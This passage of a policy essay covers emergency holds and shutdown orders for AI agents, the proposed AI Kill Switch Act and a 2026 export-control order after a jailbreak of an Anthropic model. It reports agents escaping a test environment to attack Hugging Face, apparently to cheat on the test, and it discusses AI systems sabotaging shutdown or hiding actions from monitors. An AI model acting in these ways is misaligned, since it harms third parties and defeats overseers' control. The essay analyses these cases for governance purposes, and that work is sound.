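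Some of the waiting actions will no longer be wanted, since a price may have changed or a person may have paid the bill by hand. Agents should recheck their instructions and the current facts before they continue. Owners should also be able to cancel actions during the hold, as traders could during the five-second pause in 2010.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do damage too, for example when it has deleted an old customer database but hasn't finished writing the new one. The agent may also have handed part of the work to other agents, which keep going after it stops. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for systems that track delegated work so that overseers can stop all of it, and for procedures to resume it safely if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted.

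### Setting off a hold on purpose

An automatic hold gives anyone who can trigger it the power to stop other people's work. A seller could trigger a hold on an online marketplace just before a rival's sale by flooding it with pointless transactions. An attacker could trigger a hold on a company's security agents and break in while they are stopped.

Mohammadi found a version of this problem within a single company. When all its agents draw on one risk budget, a rogue group can use it up and leave the others unable to act. In Mohammadi's simulation, an innocent group completed only 48% of its work. Capping the rogue group's share at 60% of the budget raised that to 89%.

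If one owner's agents cause a surge in a marketplace, the hold should likewise stop only that owner's agents. A general pause should require unusual activity from many owners. Charging for each transaction would also make a fake surge more expensive, although it would charge honest users too.

Exempting important agents from holds protects them from sabotage, but it also makes them attractive to attackers. A better compromise for security agents may be to let them keep watching and blocking intruders during a hold, but not delete data or grant new access.

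### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Exchanges can stop trading quickly because almost all public orders pass through a few connected organisations. On each of the four days in March 2020, one set of messages halted more than 9,000 shares and funds. But the halts didn't reach everyone at once. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. CME, which didn't receive the automatic messages, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its contracts manually about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

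Most AI agents have no equivalent of an exchange. They use thousands of websites and services, and Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation can see its own agents but not the wider pattern. A hold is most practical where many agents already depend on one operator, such as a marketplace, a payment network or a company that hosts AI models. Elsewhere, stopping the agents may take a government order.

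Markets also have a standard measure of trouble in the S&P 500, which software recalculates every second. No single number measures the harm from a leaked medical file, a wrongly deleted archive and a bad purchase, so a detector for agents has to assess what each action means. Its mistakes are therefore harder to predict than those of a 7% threshold.

Finally, exchanges can cancel trades. After the flash crash they cancelled the worst ones within hours, which repaired some of the damage that a late or narrow hold had failed to prevent. After Knight Capital's error, though, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, and the firm had to bear nearly all of its loss. When an agent publishes a private file, the disclosure can't be undone, so a hold on that kind of action has to start before the file leaves the company's systems.

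## Ordering an emergency stop and hearing the appeal

If no automatic hold catches a dangerous agent, a government may have to order its developer to switch it off. A hearing before the order could take weeks, and the damage might be complete by then. In emergencies, American law lets officials act first and hear objections afterwards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law in a similar way to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The government acted about a day after receiving a warning and lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

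### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law". That usually means telling people what the government plans to do and letting them respond before it acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court gave three factors for deciding how much process the government owes, and when:

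1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. what extra procedure would cost the government and the public in money, effort or delay.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and people in his position typically waited more than a year for a decision from a later one. The Court accepted this because such cases rest largely on written medical reports, which it thought fairly reliable, and because Eldridge would receive back pay if he won.

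In an emergency, the third factor can outweigh the others. The Court had already ruled in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908) that city inspectors could seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first hearing from the warehouse. The owner could sue afterwards. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), it let the FDA seize food supplements that weren't dangerous but were sold with misleading claims.

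*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved something closer to an AI shutdown. A federal law let inspectors stop a mine at once if it put the public in imminent danger. The government had to answer a mining company's request for temporary relief within five days, and the stop expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because of both the law's fairly specific standards and the prompt review.

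The Court has also set limits. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but violated the Constitution by not guaranteeing him a prompt one afterwards. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court required a hearing before the government seized a house in Hawaii, because a house can't be hidden or moved.

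A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side only if the applicant gives specific facts showing that irreparable harm would happen before the other side could respond. The order lasts at most 14 days, although the judge can extend it by the same period for good cause. The other side can ask on two days' notice to have it lifted. Whoever wants the restriction to continue has to return to court and justify it.

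### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ended.

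The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models, since Anthropic can't have earned anything in 2025 from a model it released in June 2026. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill calls for revised definitions within 90 days and every year after.

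Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill recognises four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
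- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last kind could be very broad. The bill gives examples, such as a system that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), but doesn't limit the category to them. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and reorganizes the wrong folder might technically qualify.

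Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The listed steps range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. When writing the rules on technical ability, the Secretary must also consider requiring intermediate steps: slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users what is happening, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check.

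The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order.

The five-day limit matches the mining law's. But an AI company would stay shut down if the Secretary did nothing, whereas a mine could reopen if officials failed to hold their hearing within 30 days. The bill also doesn't promise the company a hearing or written reasons at this stage. After *Barry v. Barchi*, a court might find that inadequate, particularly if the court's own review took months.

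Penalties would come only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. They could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million earns about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. For a company earning $50 billion a year, that penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue, and defying an order could be profitable. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably be the more serious threat.

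### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the June case, but the bill's text does not fit either one very well.

The bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the attack occurred "during an internal evaluation", which would exclude it. The bill also requires that the model be one the company offers to others, and one of the two models was unreleased.

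There is a reasonable argument that the exclusion doesn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they broke into another company's servers. They also seem to have been pursuing a goal OpenAI hadn't intended, since the outside investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A lawyer for OpenAI would rely on those words and might well win. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

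Even if the attack qualified, the order would probably have come too late. OpenAI understood what had happened on 19 July, so its report would have been due on 3 August, five days after it shut down the last version of the research model. If OpenAI had instead recognised a covered incident at the first alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents obtained Hugging Face's internal data.

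A similar problem arises because the power to issue an emergency order begins only after an incident has occurred, although the bill asks the Secretary to consider graduated measures for a "credible risk" of one. If officials learned on Monday that an agent would probably disable a hospital network on Tuesday, they would have to wait, unless the agent had already done something on the list. The mining law avoided this problem by covering "imminent danger". The case for waiting is that officials can imagine a risk from almost any powerful model, and a past event is easier to verify. Requiring imminent danger and having orders expire quickly would address most of that worry.

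A company also can't switch off copies of a model that it doesn't control. If it has published the model's weights, people can keep running the model on their own computers whatever the Secretary orders.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners for defensive work, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday during a call with White House officials about another subject. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told the same day.

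The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company got. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down over an unexplained "national security threat". A source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

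The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons for the restrictions.

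The order didn't formally apply to American users. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### What each side said

Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

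The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

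The technical evidence released since then favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

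Officials may have had other evidence. Nolan cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion wasn't clear. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was right, acting within a day looks much more reasonable.

On the *Mathews* factors, Anthropic and its customers had a great deal to lose, and the risk of error was high because the company couldn't answer evidence it hadn't seen. Running Amazon's prompts on a few rival models would have been an easy extra safeguard and might have taken an afternoon. The public had already been using Fable 5 for three days, so a few more hours would have mattered only if someone was about to exploit the jailbreak for something other models couldn't do. However, courts defer heavily to the executive on national security, so Anthropic might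 still have lost.

### The legal basis and the missing review

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

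The department sends such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they are private and typically concern semiconductor sales to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies another weakness. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, isn't an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

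The usual checks on an agency mostly didn't apply. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements, including public comment and the Act's ordinary route to judicial review. But the export statute has its own interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties, including Lieu, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked when officials had first warned Anthropic and what would lead them to lift the order.

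In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but needn't sign off on is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such evaluations. Anthropic says researchers from that centre agree that both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but nobody has published the evaluation.

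No court ruled on the order. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its own lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An emergency order can easily end before a judge rules on it, which leaves the government free to use the same doubtful power again.

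### How the restrictions ended

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in which Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. Fable 5 stayed under full control until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the restrictions. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

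Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it interrupts harmless coding work more often. To meet Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

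Some of those commitments may be sensible, and Anthropic was already sharing models with the government before release. But the original letter had no expiry date and no published test for lifting it, so the company was negotiating while its best product was switched off. The company would have found it hard to refuse a condition unrelated to the jailbreak.

Lieu argues that the episode shows why his bill is necessary, because Washington had to improvise with a trade law whose only options were inaction or a worldwide shutdown. The bill's review process would have been quicker. Anthropic could have petitioned until Sunday 14 June, and the Secretary would have had to answer by the 19th, 11 days before the controls ended. But the bill wouldn't have authorised the order, because people had tricked Fable 5 into helping them, and neither model had resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused deaths.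 Unless Congress also changed export law, the Commerce Department could still send the same letter.

### Europe hears the company first

The European Commission has had comparable powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have the provider withdraw it. Before taking such steps, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers.

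The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The company has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. As in the American bill, the measure stays in force during a challenge unless the judges suspend it.

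Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the American bill's highest daily penalty.

The Commission hasn't moved quickly so far. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The report came 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The law's start date explains little of the delay, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only 12 days after that disclosure and it had reportedly questioned both companies by mid-October. Investigating past conduct is less urgent than stopping an attack, but the urgent procedure remains untested.

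The testing problem also arises in Europe, where the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't apply to the escapes. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent ends up inside a third party's servers.

### Which safeguards can wait

| | Hearing before the order | When the order expires | First review |
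|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order without notice | No | 14 days, extendable by 14 | As early as possible |
| Emergency stop of a mine | No | 30 days, unless officials hold a hearing | Within 5 days of a request |
| June 2026 export letter | No | No date | No deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No date | Within 5 days of a petition; silence means refusal |
| European Commission, ordinary case | At least 10 working days to respond | No fixed date | Before the order |
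| European Commission, urgent case | No | No fixed date | As soon as possible afterwards |

A full hearing, interagency approval, a report to the legislature and a court's ruling on difficult legal questions can all follow an emergency order, because they take too long to come first. Penalties and any order to delete a model permanently should wait until after a hearing. The bill provides for this delay in the case of penalties, and collecting a fine a month later rarely puts anyone in danger. The bill's requirement to preserve the weights is valuable because it keeps a mistaken shutdown at least technically reversible.

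Some safeguards work only if they are in place by the time an emergency stop is ordered. A legislature has to define in advance what justifies an order, or officials will stretch the closest existing law to fit, as they did in June. The official who issues the order should record the evidence at the time, so that a reviewer can tell whether it existed then. Before issuing the order, the official should also normally show the company the evidence and give it an hour or two to reply, unless the warning would cause harm. For example, the agent might be able to read its developer's messages and act before the shutdown.

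Companies also have to be able to carry out a narrow order before they receive one. In June a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. The bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use may therefore be as useful as the shutdown power. Officials should also check who depends on the system, since a shutdown can do serious harm.

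An emergency stop that was justified when ordered can stop being justified within a week. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $10 million a day and would prevent $100 million of harm a day if the danger is real. At a 20% chance of real danger, the stop prevents an expected $20 million of harm a day, twice what it costs. If a week of testing reduces the chance to 2%, the expected benefit falls to $2 million a day, and each further day of shutdown wastes $8 million. Keeping the order for another 11 days, the difference between the bill's timetable and what happened in June, would waste $88 million.

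An emergency order should therefore lapse after a week or two unless the government persuades someone independent to extend it. An overworked agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous system restart, but a government that believes a model threatens national security can be expected to file on time, and a judge could grant a few extra days while considering the request.

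## Delegating review to faster bodies

A judge might review one emergency shutdown in a week, but no court could review every payment and deletion that automatic holds stop in a day. Governments have long delegated such work to faster reviewers, such as specialist panels or private inspectors. In aviation, the US government delegated much of it to employees of the company under review. Fast-track review, which has a shorter deadline than the ordinary procedure, has a mixed record. Its worst failures have had more to do with whom the reviewers depended on than with how fast they worked.

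### Where the time comes from

Suppose a fraudster registers a misspelling of a bank's name as a web address. The bank can sue, or it can use the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), an arbitration procedure from 1999 that usually takes about two months. In 2013 ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, launched a quicker procedure, the Uniform Rapid Suspension System (URS), for newer endings such as .shop. A URS case takes around three weeks.

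The organisation handling the complaint checks the paperwork within two business days. The registry then has 24 hours to lock the address so that its owner can't transfer it. The owner has 14 days to reply, and an examiner normally decides within three to five days after that.

ICANN saved time mainly by narrowing the question, since the owner still gets about two-thirds of those three weeks to respond. The examiner considers only clear-cut trademark abuse and must reject any complaint that raises a genuine dispute about the facts, though the bank can then pursue it under the UDRP. The penalty is also milder, because a successful complaint suspends the address until its registration runs out, whereas the UDRP can transfer it to the bank. Some of the checking happens later, since an owner who missed the deadline can still ask for a fresh review within six months.

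The mild penalty makes the URS less attractive. The World Intellectual Property Organization alone handles about 6,000 domain disputes a year under the UDRP and similar policies, while the URS receives a few hundred at most, partly because companies would rather own the address. The lock also leaves the fraudster's website running while the case is pending. For a live scam, a bank is better off calling the company hosting the site, which can remove it within hours.

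Three weeks is far too slow for overseeing an AI agent, but limiting the review to a narrow question is worth copying. Deciding whether an agent is safe could take months, but a specialist with the right records could find out in perhaps 20 minutes whether a bank account belongs to the supplier named on an invoice.

### How many reviewers it takes

In the example fleet, a detector that checks only hard-to-reverse actions produces about 22 holds a day, and one that checks every action produces about 2,000. The company's own staff need five minutes to review each hold, but an outsider needs 20 because they have to read the background first. At that rate, 22 holds take 440 minutes, just under one reviewer's eight-hour day, and 2,000 holds take 667 hours, which would require about 83 reviewers.

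One reviewer can finish 22 holds, but if holds arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 220 minutes before the reviewer opens the file. A second reviewer cuts that wait to about five minutes, although each reviewer will then be idle for more than half the day. A fast body needs this spare capacity, but a budget office will be tempted to remove it.

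Sharing reviewers between companies makes the spare capacity cheaper.

| Arrangement | Reviewers on duty | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| One company with one reviewer | 1 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| One company with two reviewers | 2 | 5 minutes |
| 100 such companies, each with two reviewers | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 100 such companies sharing one body | 100 | Under a minute |

This is a good argument for a shared review body, whether public or private. It depends on the companies' holds arriving independently, which they would not do if a popular AI model developed the same fault everywhere at once. It also depends on a reviewer being able to switch between a hospital's files and a shipping company's without slowing down. Night cover costs extra, because staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, allowing for holidays.

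Even with sharing, 83 reviewers per company would be too many for any plausible budget. Software could do some of the reviewing, but someone would then have to check the software.

### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also save time by approving a change before anyone makes it. A company whose AI program reads medical scans may want to retrain it every few months. A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application, and for most devices the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to respond. Four updates a year would mean up to 360 days of review.

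In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In its guidance for AI devices, completed two years later, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. After approval, the maker doesn't have to apply again for a change that fits the plan and passes its tests. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner as long as the program still detects at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. To have the program diagnose a second disease, the maker would normally have to apply again.

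The FDA still asks the difficult questions, but only once. It then trusts the maker to run the tests honestly and to recognise when a change falls outside the plan. The FDA has had this power for only four years, which is too short a time to show whether the benefit to patients from faster updates has outweighed the harm from missed errors.

A similar plan could let a company double its purchasing agent's spending limit after 5,000 payments with an acceptable error rate. But a program that reads scans is much easier to score, because doctors can establish the right answers beforehand. There is no comparable set of answers for an agent that books travel, writes code and negotiates prices. Replacing the agent's underlying model could change its behaviour in all of these tasks, so a plan should treat a new model as a new application.

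### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is testing a schedule that reduces physician review as an AI system handles more patients. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

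Reviewing this many patients can catch common mistakes but will often miss rare ones. If the physician finds no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If there are none among the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 patients include none.

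The physician would then take a long time to find a dangerous prescription in the weekly samples. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20. A dangerous one would occur about every five weeks, but the physician would see one about once a year.

For acne this is probably acceptable, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. That restriction does more than the reviews to limit rare disasters. The same schedule would be reckless for an agent that deletes hospital records, because the 101st decision would be reviewed only afterwards, when the records could already be gone.

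Anyone copying the schedule should add a pass mark to each stage, so that oversight loosens because the agent did well, not just because it reached patient 101. A new model should also start again at the first stage.

### The federal review before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, applies fast-track review to whole AI models. President Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the review with other officials. The government would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

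Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which developers and officials would choose together. These partners get the model early to strengthen their own defences, and the public may wait longer. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) counts the cut as one of two notable changes from the draft.

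The narrow question helps the NSA work quickly but leaves out most of what can go wrong with an agent. A model with modest hacking skills can still delete the wrong archive, for example. Officials also have the model for no more than 30 days, and they don't have to reach a conclusion. In principle, a developer could release a model on day 31 whatever the NSA had found, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

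In practice, refusal may be risky. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center is a liberal advocacy group that often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the programme as involuntary preapproval in June. Because OpenAI agreed to the request, nobody can prove what would have happened if it had refused.

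Twelve days is quick for a government review, but outsiders don't know what officials tested or what would have led them to say no. The review also couldn't address how OpenAI ran its own experiments, because a review before release comes too late for accidents during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet on the day of the Axios report.

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In late August the NSA's deputy director also declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains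 hidden*). It remained unpublished as of 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed even the range of models it covers as unknown.

There is good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because developers might train their models to do badly on it. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines or to the process for contesting a finding. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for the review months ahead, while a small one may have to guess what the rules are.

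The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have the advantage of not taking money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers such as OpenAI than of the NSA. The Federation accepts that the extra step of outside assessment would take time.

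Critics who want stronger rules may still find part of the order worth keeping. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order creates the main thing a mandatory system would need, a government test of when a model becomes dangerous.

### Private regulators in theory and in California

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes delegating much more. Under this plan, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must buy regulation from one of them but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any whose clients miss the target. A private regulator could hire engineers at market salaries and change its methods in a week, without a comment period.

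The plan depends on an outcome that the government can measure, such as self-driving car crashes, which happen often enough to count. But when the goal is to prevent a disaster that might happen once in 20 years, a careless regulator will be cheaper than a careful one and have the same record for most of that time.

California adopted part of the idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The law sets no date for designating the first one.

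The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a companion law, AB 1405, which requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors can't audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law.

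SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and it sets no deadline for an IVO to finish an assessment. It therefore lacks the mandate and the measurable target in Hadfield and Clark's plan. For now, it would provide a list of qualified reviewers that a later law could use for urgent cases.

The bill was originally much more ambitious. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and developers could have used certification from those bodies as a defence against claims that a certified model had caused injury or property damage.

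| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the private bodies | What their approval means in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | The court presumes the developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| Later drafts | A new state AI commission | No such presumption |
| Final law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

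The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains why the original defence alarmed people. Suppose a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious faults and uses it anyway, and one of its cars kills a pedestrian. Under the original defence, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of bodies to qualify.

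The bill's author agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption, and later drafts removed the presumption too, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The proposed commission was also dropped. An earlier draft had required it to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law directs the agency to consider existing standards.

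The result is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, wanted in 2025. They argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards and ignore bad ones. Removing the defence also removed the main reason for companies to volunteer. A company might still want an audit to reassure customers, but it may worry that critical findings will help somebody sue.

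OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. Virginia has moved more cautiously, passing a law to study independent verification before deciding whether to adopt it.

### What happened at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the longest experience of delegating safety review. Its designees, private individuals and organisations, did more than 90% of its certification work in 2004, according to the Government Accountability Office. Large manufacturers can run their own review units, whose members check designs on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer.

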